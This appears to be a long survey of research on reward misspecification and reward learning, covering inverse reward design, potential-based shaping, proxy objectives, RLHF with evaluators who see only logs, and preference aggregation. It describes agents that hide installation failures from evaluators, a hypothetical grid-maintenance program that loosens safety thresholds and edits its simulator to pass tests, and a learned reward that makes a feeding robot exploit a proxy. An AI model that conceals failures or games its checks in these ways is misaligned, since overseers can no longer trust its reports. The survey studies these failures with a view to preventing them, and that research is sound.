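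One example is a program that buys plane tickets. Its user would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right ticket from a training list, which is a nonstop flight for $7, but she forgets to include overnight flights in the reward. The program later buys a cheap overnight flight. Ordinary IRD does not solve this, because it can infer from her reward only that the $7 flight was the best on the list.

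Active IRD asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, both worse than the $7 flight. By choosing the second, she shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The program selects questions whose answers it can't predict but that she is likely to find easy. If she never makes mistakes, picking the best of five reward functions has only five possible results, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 rankings.

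In simulations with 20 features, small random questions led to better choices in new environments than full IRD after as few as five questions, although larger questions were better at the start. Actively choosing the questions improved the results further. Questions about simple linear rewards were enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, if the candidates for the true reward included rewards with such interactions.

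The simulated designers made errors exactly as the inference assumed, with the same β, so these results don't test the error model. Overnight flights were on the training list, even though they made no difference to the best choice, but the training map contained no lava. Questions about the training environment therefore can't reveal the weight of lava, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. The robot would have to show the designer a new map that contains lava, and the paper leaves the design of such environments to future work.

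### A separate reward for each map

Designers who do think of many situations have another problem, because a change that fixes the behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different proxy for each environment. They treat every proxy as separate evidence about one true reward and multiply the likelihoods:

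posterior for w ∝ prior for w × P(w̃₁ given w) × P(w̃₂ given w) × …

Suppose the designer adds the lava map to her training maps and writes a second proxy that ignores grass and penalises lava by 10. This proxy makes the robot take the detour. Under the earlier assumptions, the probability that the true weight of lava is −10 rises from one third to 89%, and the average weight becomes −8.9. Even a planner that isn't cautious now avoids lava. The evidence about grass still comes from the first map.

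Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. On the grid maps, separate rewards did better even when the researchers also applied IRD to the single reward.

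Writing separate rewards had the clearest advantage over writing a joint one when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains, both tasks were easy, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as the joint one. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps that few reward functions solve were harder for designers, but they also gave more information about the true reward.

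Participants saw the desired route and had to find weights that produced it. A real designer also has to decide what the robot should do, and her maps will not include terrain she never imagines.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

The robot can't learn the weight of lava because lava never came up. Part of a reward can stay unknown even if the agent visits every state. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

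new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · (average Φ of the next state)

Potential-based shaping subtracts each state's potential at one step of a trajectory and adds it back at the next, with the same discount. Everything cancels except the starting state's potential, so every policy's value changes by the same amount.

For the houseplant from the first section, let Φ be 2 for moist soil and 0 for dry soil, with γ = 0.9.

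| Situation and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, water | 1 | −0.8 |
| Dry, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Moist, water | −1 | −0.8 |
| Moist, wait | 0 | 2 |

The shaped reward penalises watering dry soil, but every policy starting from dry soil has the same value as under the original reward. As with the broken moisture probe, the difference matters only when circumstances change. In a heatwave, when the soil is dry every morning whether or not the robot watered it, the best policy is to water every day under the original reward but never to water under the shaped one.

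Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the general result and credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). For an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by such a shaping term. Each state has one potential, which accounts for the one free dimension per state that remained when an observer watched this kind of expert.

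Economists remove this freedom by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. Suppose we know that waiting always earns 0. Waiting in dry soil leads back to dry soil, so Φ(dry) must equal 0.9 × Φ(dry), which means it is 0. Waiting in moist soil leads to dry soil, so Φ(moist) must also be 0, which rules out the shaped reward. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the action with the known reward was replacing the engine, which has a price. Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation, since the model can still fit any behaviour. But to predict what happens in a heatwave, an observer needs the assumed reward to be correct.

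Some machine-learning methods instead try to separate reward from potential automatically. Kang shows that one of them, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, succeeds only under strong conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that transitions are deterministic.

### Means mistaken for ends

A designer may also reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states, which we can picture as the states of a flower bed. The reward is 0 for each day the bed is resting, −1 for each day it is dug, because digging is a nuisance, and 20 for each day it is in flower. Each day the robot tries to dig a resting bed, it has a 0.01 probability of succeeding. It can then keep the bed dug or let it flower. After flowering, the bed rests again.

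A robot that always moves on to the next stage earns 0.19 a day on average. If the proxy is correct except that it gives 1 for a dug bed, moving on earns 0.21 a day under the proxy, while keeping the bed dug earns 1. The robot therefore digs forever and never grows a flower, which earns a true reward of −1 a day, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a much smaller error can have the same effect. Their proxies mix the true reward of each state with its value, meaning how good the future looks from there. However small the share of value, the robot ends up digging forever if flowers are worth enough and the bed rests for long enough. The example is vulnerable because the robot can't return often to the high-reward state, but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is only a promising step towards it.

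Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this trap. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −1 for a dug bed, the robot gains 0.9 when it digs the bed and loses 0.1 on every later day that it keeps the bed dug. The discounted losses add up to exactly 0.9, so the robot has no net gain if it keeps the bed dug forever.

Rewards learned from people's comparisons can contain the same error. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes they counted only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every clip is a single step and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the flower bed, this leads to endless digging whenever a flower is worth more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward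 and value.

There is some evidence from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained in 2018 on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The game has both of the properties that Marklund and colleagues identify, since the agent can collect the final reward only once but can stay on the ladder for any length of time. However, they concede that their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings, and their theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example.

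### Leaving out what competes for the same hours

Leaving lava out of the reward did no harm until the robot encountered lava. An omission can do harm immediately if the robot can get more of something the proxy reward includes by giving up something it leaves out.

Suppose Alice's robot works ten hours a week and divides them between plants and floors. Her true reward is the square root of the hours spent on plants plus the square root of the hours spent on floors. The proxy includes only the plants term.

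| Hours on plants | Hours on floors | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the robot starts with two hours on plants, pursuing the proxy helps Alice up to the equal split and hurts her after that. Full optimisation leaves her worse off than at the start. The omission would do no harm if the two jobs didn't compete for the robot's time.

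Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a flawed proxy leads to disaster. They cite a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among earlier work on catastrophic reward hacking, but consider it unclear whether the scenarios in that work are easy to avoid. Their own argument concerns proxies that score only outcomes, and it measures how much information about the true reward such a proxy must contain to be safe:

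information in bits ≥ D / p

Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might be in, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. Here p is the highest of these averages. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to be right about many of them. Random behaviour is fairly safe in this model, because it takes skill to reach the rare outcomes that a flawed proxy happens to reward.

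A program that maintains the software of an electricity grid illustrates the danger. It earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer can patch each loophole once she knows about it, but she can't list them all in advance.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe proxy may need millions or billions of terabytes, but this depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Consider a simple version of their model in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, p is one in a million, and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety. D is then 5.5 bits, and the bound is 5.5 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. Their estimate starts from the length of a full description of an outcome. But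 if safe outcomes are fairly common, picking one out takes few bits, however long its description is.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. But a learned reward is useful because similar outcomes tend to have similar rewards. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the bound stays large if outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable together. The argument is valid under that assumption, but a group as broad as "the lights stay on" would be much easier to reach than any one detailed outcome within it.

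They also prove a more hopeful result. If the policies that look equally good beforehand really differ in quality, then however little information the proxy may contain, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. Alice's robot shows the same pattern when it moves from two hours on plants to five. The theorem does not specify when a designer should stop optimising, and in Alice's case the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

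### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

An auditor may want to know which reward explains a trained model's behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian inference to estimate that reward. They trained a language model to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then paired its continuations of various prompts with the original model's, and assumed that the trained model's text was preferred in each pair.

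Bou and colleagues define each candidate reward as a weighted sum of numerical features of the text. They start with a normal distribution around 0 for every weight and update it on the pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. The auditor can use the resulting distribution over rewards to flag prompts where the inferred reward is unreliable. As a final check, they retrained the original model on the average inferred reward, and they report that toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

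This check is more convincing than another of their measures, which tracks how much the distribution narrows as the auditor adds data. They treat narrowing as evidence that the true objective is becoming clearer, and widening as a warning of conflict or error. But with this prior and the Bradley–Terry model, a fully converged fit can't widen. The precision of each weight (one divided by its variance) equals the old precision plus a term that is never negative, whatever the data. Random preferences, or data from a model whose true reward is not a weighted sum of these features, would therefore narrow the distribution too.

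If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight keeps its original distribution, as the weight of lava does. For example, if both models always write in English, the comparisons can't show how a reply in French should affect the inferred reward. To find out, an auditor has to collect pairs in which the language differs.

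## An evaluator who sees only part of what the agent did

A person who compares an agent's runs may not see everything the agent did. Training on those comparisons can then push the agent towards behaviour that only looks good.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem with an agent that installs software. The agent sees the state of the computer, but the evaluator sees only a log. In the first task, the agent should install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it in a way that keeps any failure out of the log. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

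| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log says about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 |
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 |
| CUDA fails, with normal logging | Error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, with the failure hidden | Nothing | −5 |

A hidden failure is worth 1 less than a visible one because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

### From a log to an estimated return

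A log that says nothing about CUDA has two possible explanations. Suppose the evaluator thinks each is equally likely. She then estimates the return as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. In general, her estimate after seeing a log o is

estimated return = Σ B(s given o) · G(s)

where B(s given o) is the probability she gives to run s, and G(s) is the true return of that run. Lang and colleagues assume that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these estimates in place of the true returns.

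The estimates are −2 for a hidden failure and −4 for a visible one, so she prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer the visible failure 73% of the time.

Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. It treats her choice as a judgement of the run itself, so the reward model learns to score a hidden failure 2 higher than a visible one. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that RLHF favours the policies with the highest average estimated return, if each run always produces the same observations and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. They add that the result covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

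### Deceptive inflation

Suppose an attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time.

| Policy after installing the driver | True value | Value as the evaluator estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide failures | 3 | 4.5 |

Normal logging is best, but RLHF selects a policy that hides failures. Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error as the amount by which the estimated return exceeds the true return, averaged over the policy's runs, with runs that aren't overestimated counted as 0. This error is 0 with normal logging and 1.5 for the policy that hides failures, because half the runs fail and the evaluator overestimates each failed run by 3.

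A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its overestimation error and its estimated value are both higher. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. The agent doesn't need to know that an evaluator exists, because the learned reward already favours the runs that mislead her.

The outcome depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. If she assigns probability p to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing, she estimates the return as 1 − 6p. This is higher than −4, the return of a visible failure, as long as p is below 5/6. Above that, RLHF chooses normal logging, which is the right policy. In simulated training runs, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly this value of p. The threshold falls as her penalty for concealment rises, and is 1/2 when the penalty is 5 instead of 1.

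An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average. For example, if she knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA, she could rule out that it stopped after the driver, so a log with no CUDA output must mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic, and the policy also changes during training.

### Overjustification

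In the second task, the agent should install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log for NumPy shows only failures. A verbose setting also shows successes, but the evaluator dislikes how long this makes the log. The rewards after Python is installed are 0 for stopping, 5 for a success with the default log, 4 for a success with the verbose log and −1 for a failure. As in the first task, an attempt succeeds half the time.

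A silent log could now mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. The table shows the estimates of a doubtful evaluator, who gives quiet success a probability of 10%, and a trusting one, who gives it 90%.

| Policy after installing Python | True value | Estimated value, doubtful evaluator | Estimated value, trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
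| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the doubtful evaluator, RLHF trains the agent to log verbosely. The agent gives up some true reward to prove that it did the work, although the evaluator would rather not read the proof. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

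Underestimation error is defined in the same way as overestimation error, but for runs that are better than the evaluator believes. A policy shows overjustification if it has both a lower underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference policy. The doubtful evaluator underestimates each quiet success by 4.5, so the quiet policy has an underestimation error of 2.25. Verbose logging reduces this error to 0 but also lowers the true value from 2 to 1.5.

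With the trusting evaluator, RLHF produces an agent that doesn't install NumPy at all. She gives the agent credit for work she thinks it probably did, and the agent avoids the risk of a visible failure. RLHF switches between the two mistakes at a probability of 30%. No level of trust leads it to the best policy, because stopping produces the same silent log as a quiet success and never produces an error message.

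The definitions don't fit this last case well. Skipping NumPy is deceptive inflation, but it also counts as overjustification, even though the agent did nothing to justify itself and reported nothing. It meets that definition because it lowers the underestimation error from 0.25 to 0 and has a lower true value.

An evaluator's suspicion can also lead to a worse policy in the CUDA task. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that missing CUDA output means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. RLHF therefore favours trying CUDA with normal logging, which has a true value of −2.5, because the evaluator can see the attempt and doesn't suspect a hidden one.

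### Why one of the two must occur

For any policy, the two errors account for the whole gap between appearance and reality:

estimated value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

Suppose RLHF chooses a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't have the highest estimated value. Then RLHF's policy has a higher estimated value and a lower true value than the optimal policy, so the last two terms must have a larger sum for RLHF's policy. Either its overestimation error is higher, which makes this deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which makes this overjustification.

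This is the main theorem of Lang and colleagues, and it requires deterministic observations. Because the result is mostly arithmetic, it holds in any environment, but it doesn't measure how much true value the agent loses. The errors alone also don't show that a policy is bad, since an optimal policy can look better than it is and a suboptimal one can look worse.

### Rewards that produce the same comparisons

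If the developers know the evaluator's beliefs, they can interpret her choices correctly by looking for a reward whose returns, averaged over those beliefs, reproduce them. This is the same kind of average as the belief-averaged reward for the two garden switches, except that here the beliefs are the evaluator's.

The correction can still leave the reward undetermined. In the CUDA task, the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two logging settings are equally likely when she sees a success. The true return is 11 with either setting, but she would give the same estimates if the return were 31 with failures hidden and −9 with normal logging, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on that reward function would hide failures, since it would value doing so at 13 and normal logging at −6.5.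 More comparisons of the same logs can't rule this reward function out.

Let B be the table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible run. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ produces the same comparisons as the true one, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. Its average under every row of B is 0, so it never affects an estimate, and some reward function can produce it as a sum of rewards for states. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity.

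The ambiguity vanishes in the NumPy task, even though the evaluator still can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. Take the doubtful evaluator. She rates a log in which the agent fails immediately 1 below a log in which it does nothing, so a failure costs 1. If each state has a fixed reward, a failure also costs 1 after Python is installed. She can see such failures, so the developers can work out that stopping after Python must be worth 0. Her rating of the silent log is 0.5, and it mixes stopping with quiet success in proportions of 90% and 10%:

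0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × x = 0.5

So x, the value of a quiet success, is 5. The structure of the reward makes up for what she couldn't see, but only because the reward is attached to states. If the penalty for failing could be different after Python than before, her choices would no longer determine the value of a quiet success.

The ambiguity also vanishes if the evaluator sees everything, and in some cases where her view is noisy. Suppose a light reports success or failure correctly 90% of the time, and she initially considers both equally likely. Her estimates of the return after the two signals differ by 0.8 times the true difference. Because the developers know how often the light is wrong, they can recover the true difference by dividing by 0.8. If two runs always produce the same log, the developers can recover the difference only with help from the structure of the reward, as in the NumPy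 task.

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the comparisons leads to a policy that is truly optimal, as when the rewards differ only by a constant added to every return. Suppose the software comes from one of two servers, chosen at random whatever the agent does, and the evaluator knows the odds but not which server it was. Her choices don't reveal how much she cares about each server, but the agent needs only the average. In the CUDA task, the agent controls what she can't see, so the missing information affects what it should do.

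### Naive and corrected learning

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the evaluator's actual beliefs. They simulated the evaluator and gave the learner her exact choice probabilities for every pair of runs.

| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator believes when the log is silent | Naive RLHF | Corrected RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides failures | Hides failures |
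| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries CUDA with normal logging | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Uses verbose logging | Installs quietly (best) |

Naive RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four settings, and the correction fixed three of them. The remaining failure comes from the ambiguity in the CUDA task. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. They also construct a case where some rewards that fit the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than naive RLHF. Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs is therefore safe only if the ambiguity is absent or harmless, or if the learner has another way to choose among the rewards that fit the comparisons.

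The correction can also produce a better policy that looks worse to the evaluator. In the second row, she values the corrected policy at −4.4 and the naive one at −2.5, although their true values are 1 and −2.5. If the developers asked her to judge from the logs which agent behaves better, she would choose the naive one.

In four of the settings tested in the NumPy task, the naive agent used verbose logging where the theory predicted it would skip NumPy. This may be because the experiment learned a single reward for each state. The trusting evaluator overrates stopping after Python but sees failures after Python correctly, and no set of state rewards can reproduce both judgements along with her judgements of runs without Python. The fitted reward is therefore a compromise that gives stopping a lower value than she does.

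Real developers would know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be large, though, when different returns lead to nearly the same estimates. They also raise the more basic objection that nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a computer. Beliefs also differ from person to person, whereas the theory has a single evaluator with fixed preferences.

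### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about complete runs with beliefs about a few features the evaluator cares about. It cites a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, watching on video, thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known what these evaluators believed, they could have interpreted the reward as being for grasping.

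In this model, the true return of a run is a weighted sum of its features. The evaluator uses the same weights but applies them to the features she thinks are present:

true return = Σ (weight of feature) × (actual strength of feature)

evaluator's rating = Σ (weight of feature) × (strength she believes it has)

Suppose Alice again rates her plant robot from photographs while she is away, and wants healthy leaves and no puddles. One photograph shows healthy leaves but not the floor. She assumes there is no puddle and rates it 10, so healthy leaves have a weight of 10. Another shows half-healthy leaves and a damp patch that she takes for a puddle of strength 0.8. She rates it −3, and since 0.5 × 10 + 0.8w = −3, a puddle has a weight of −10. If there was in fact a full puddle outside the frame of the first photograph, the developers can now correct her rating from 10 to 0.

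Without the second photograph, they could not have found the weight of a puddle. Lang and Forré prove more generally that, when the weights could be anything, the ratings determine every run's return if and only if the actual features of each possible run are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed she saw. Alice can therefore be wrong about any particular photograph, as long as she believes at some point that she sees each kind of thing that matters, in combinations varied enough to separate their weights. The theory also covers goals that no Markov reward can express, because it doesn't require the return to be a sum of rewards for single steps.

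In exchange, the developers have to know the list of features, Alice's beliefs about them and the actual features of every run, including the puddle she couldn't see. This may be feasible for a floor, where a sensor would be enough. It is much harder if the feature is whether a long mathematical proof is correct, which is the sort of case where people most need help with evaluation. The developers could also use "goodness" as the model's only feature, but then they would have to know how good each run was before they could infer anything.

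Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement that the model be exact. A substitute model is good enough if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true one can, and if its ratings leave no ambiguity. This works if the substitute's features can be translated linearly into the evaluator's in a way that respects her beliefs. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, because researchers have found linear maps from language models' internal representations to concepts people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary, and the paper is theoretical. Nobody yet knows whether a pretrained model would represent an evaluator's mistaken beliefs accurately enough, and an error in representing them would cause errors in the inferred values. Most of the theory also assumes that the evaluator can state her rating as a number, which people find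 harder than choosing between two runs.

### When the reward model lacks the information

Even if the labels are based on everything that matters, the reward model can learn the wrong thing from them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence of this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. They used a known true reward to generate preferences between runs and fitted a reward model to about 52,000 of these preferences. They then trained one policy on the reward model and another, for comparison, on the true reward.

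The robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials, and the one trained on the learned reward in 60%. Yet the learned reward had predicted 97.6% of the preferences in a separate test set.

The comparison shows that the failure arose when the reward model was fitted. Policy training worked well with the right reward, so the task was not too hard for the algorithm. Training also succeeded in raising the learned reward. The policy trained on that reward scored an average of 277 on it, while the policy that was more successful at the task scored only 124, so training for longer on the learned reward would not have helped.

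The reward model had learned to reward lowering the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative when the spoon passes the mouth, instead of the absolute distance. The two distances are equal when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most of the runs in the data. The trained robot lowered the signed distance further by moving the spoon past the mouth, towards the back of the person's head. The test set couldn't reveal the mistake because its runs came from the same source as the training data.

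In this experiment, the reward model received all the information it needed, so hidden features can't explain the result. In further experiments, Tien and colleagues found that withholding features the preferences depend on can make the problem worse. If the reward model's inputs don't show whether there is still food on the spoon, for instance, the reward has to depend on whatever usually accompanies successful feeding, such as the position of the spoon. A robot can then earn a high reward by bringing an empty spoon to the right place. Unlike in the software tasks, where the evaluator lacked information that the reward model had, the reward model here lacks information that the labels depend on, so modelling the evaluator's beliefs would not help.

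### Inferring the hidden state from an imperfect model

A learner that can't see the state may still be able to estimate it from earlier observations. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a method that does this. The method first learns a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations each state produces. It then uses the model to compute a belief state at every step of every recorded run. Finally, it fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the preferences, using features averaged over those beliefs.

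The learned model is never exactly right, so each step can add a new error to the beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that these errors stay bounded on average if the process forgets its past quickly enough, and they derive an upper bound on the error in the reward:

reward error ≲ (sampling error) + (error from wrong beliefs) + (error from regularisation)

Regularisation is an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some feature. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The other two terms don't directly shrink as N grows. With the recommended amount of regularisation, their sum is roughly proportional to the square root of the error in the beliefs. To halve this part of the bound, the developers would have to cut the belief error to a quarter, which requires a better model of the environment rather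 than more comparisons.

Real errors may be much smaller than the bound, which contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. If returns can range from −5 to 5, this factor is already about 22,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for separating the sources of error than for estimating how many comparisons a developer needs to collect.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the evaluator's preferences follow the beliefs an ideal reasoner would form from the same observations and the true dynamics. So the method corrects for the learner's errors but assumes the evaluator's beliefs are right. It doesn't protect against an agent that leads a trusting evaluator to misread a silent log. The reward guarantee also covers only a fixed set of recorded runs, not the new situations that a policy trained on the reward starts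 to visit, which is where the feeding robot failed.

The condition on forgetting is demanding as well. Take any two hidden states and the same action, and measure how much the probability distributions over the next state overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Let κ_P be the smallest such overlap, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations that two states produce. The theorem requires

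(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

If κ_Φ is 0.5, for example, κ_P must be above 0.6, so the next state must depend only weakly on the current one. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic processes. Software installation is one of them. An installed package will almost certainly still be there at the next step, and a missing one won't appear unless the agent installs it. κ_P is therefore close to 0, and the condition fails however informative the log is.

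## Preference data pooled from people with different aims

Suppose the company that makes Alice's robot asks its customers to compare fertilisers and trains one reward model on all the answers. Fertiliser A is scented and fertiliser B is not. For 60% of customers, who enjoy the scent a little, A is worth 1 more than B. The other 40% are allergic, and for them A is worth 10 less. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons, but the average effect of choosing A is

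0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, so every robot will use A, although B is better by 3.4 on average.

Unlike the evaluator of the software logs, who saw too little of what the agent did, these customers know both products well, but the data don't record who is allergic. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was applying, or a lapse of judgement. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which badly hurts the few who need it.

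### Rewards that rank options like an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the sum of its win rates against each of the others.

A third fertiliser, C, is unscented but stains the pot. Everyone prefers B to C. The 60% who like the scent rank the three A, B, C, and the 40% with the allergy rank them B, C, A.

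| Option | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so A still beats B by 60 to 40. But the fitted rewards are now 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so B has the highest score and the model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time.

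The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Suppose B has the higher Borda score but A's fitted reward is at least as high as B's. The model then predicts that A wins at least as often as B, both against every other option and when the two are compared. A's predicted total is therefore at least as high as B's, which contradicts their Borda scores.

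This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from shared features, which can cause worse errors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. This can happen because the same weights are fitted to all comparisons at once, and the weights that fit best overall may get the unanimous comparison wrong.

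The result also depends on which comparisons the company collects. If it draws both options in each comparison at random, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn. For language models, many paraphrases of one poor answer can therefore determine which of two good answers gets the higher reward, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not help. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated people's rewards from their answers to 1,519 survey questions. Changing how often each answer came up in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136 of them.

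Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. This can also reverse the result, because A then beats both alternatives and ranks first.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so those raters get the scented fertiliser they wanted.

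An advantage of Borda count is that it favours options most people find acceptable over options that divide them. Here it protects the customers with allergies, but only by accident. If the 40% merely disliked the scent and lost 1 instead of 10, A would be better on average by 0.2, yet the Borda scores would be the same. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest Borda score but the lowest average reward.

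### Why no other formula recovers the average

The answers are the same whether the allergic customers lose 1 or 10, so the company cannot use them to work out which option is better on average, however it processes them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for every method that uses only pooled comparisons. They also describe a case in which pooling is harmless because the hidden context acts like random error, independent for each option and with the same distribution. The fitted reward then ranks options by their average value. This description can fit raters' occasional mistakes but not an allergy to one product.

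Some methods don't use a reward. Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average reward when each rater supplies one comparison and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that setting, Borda count can do about twice as badly in the worst case, or worse. But a good guarantee over all possible populations doesn't ensure a good result for the customers in a particular one. Nash learning would choose A in both fertiliser examples, because A beats each rival by 60 to 40.

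### Fitting a distribution to each option

Distributional preference learning keeps some of the disagreement that a single reward hides. For each option, the model predicts a distribution of rewards. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced reward values. In both, the spread represents hidden context, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

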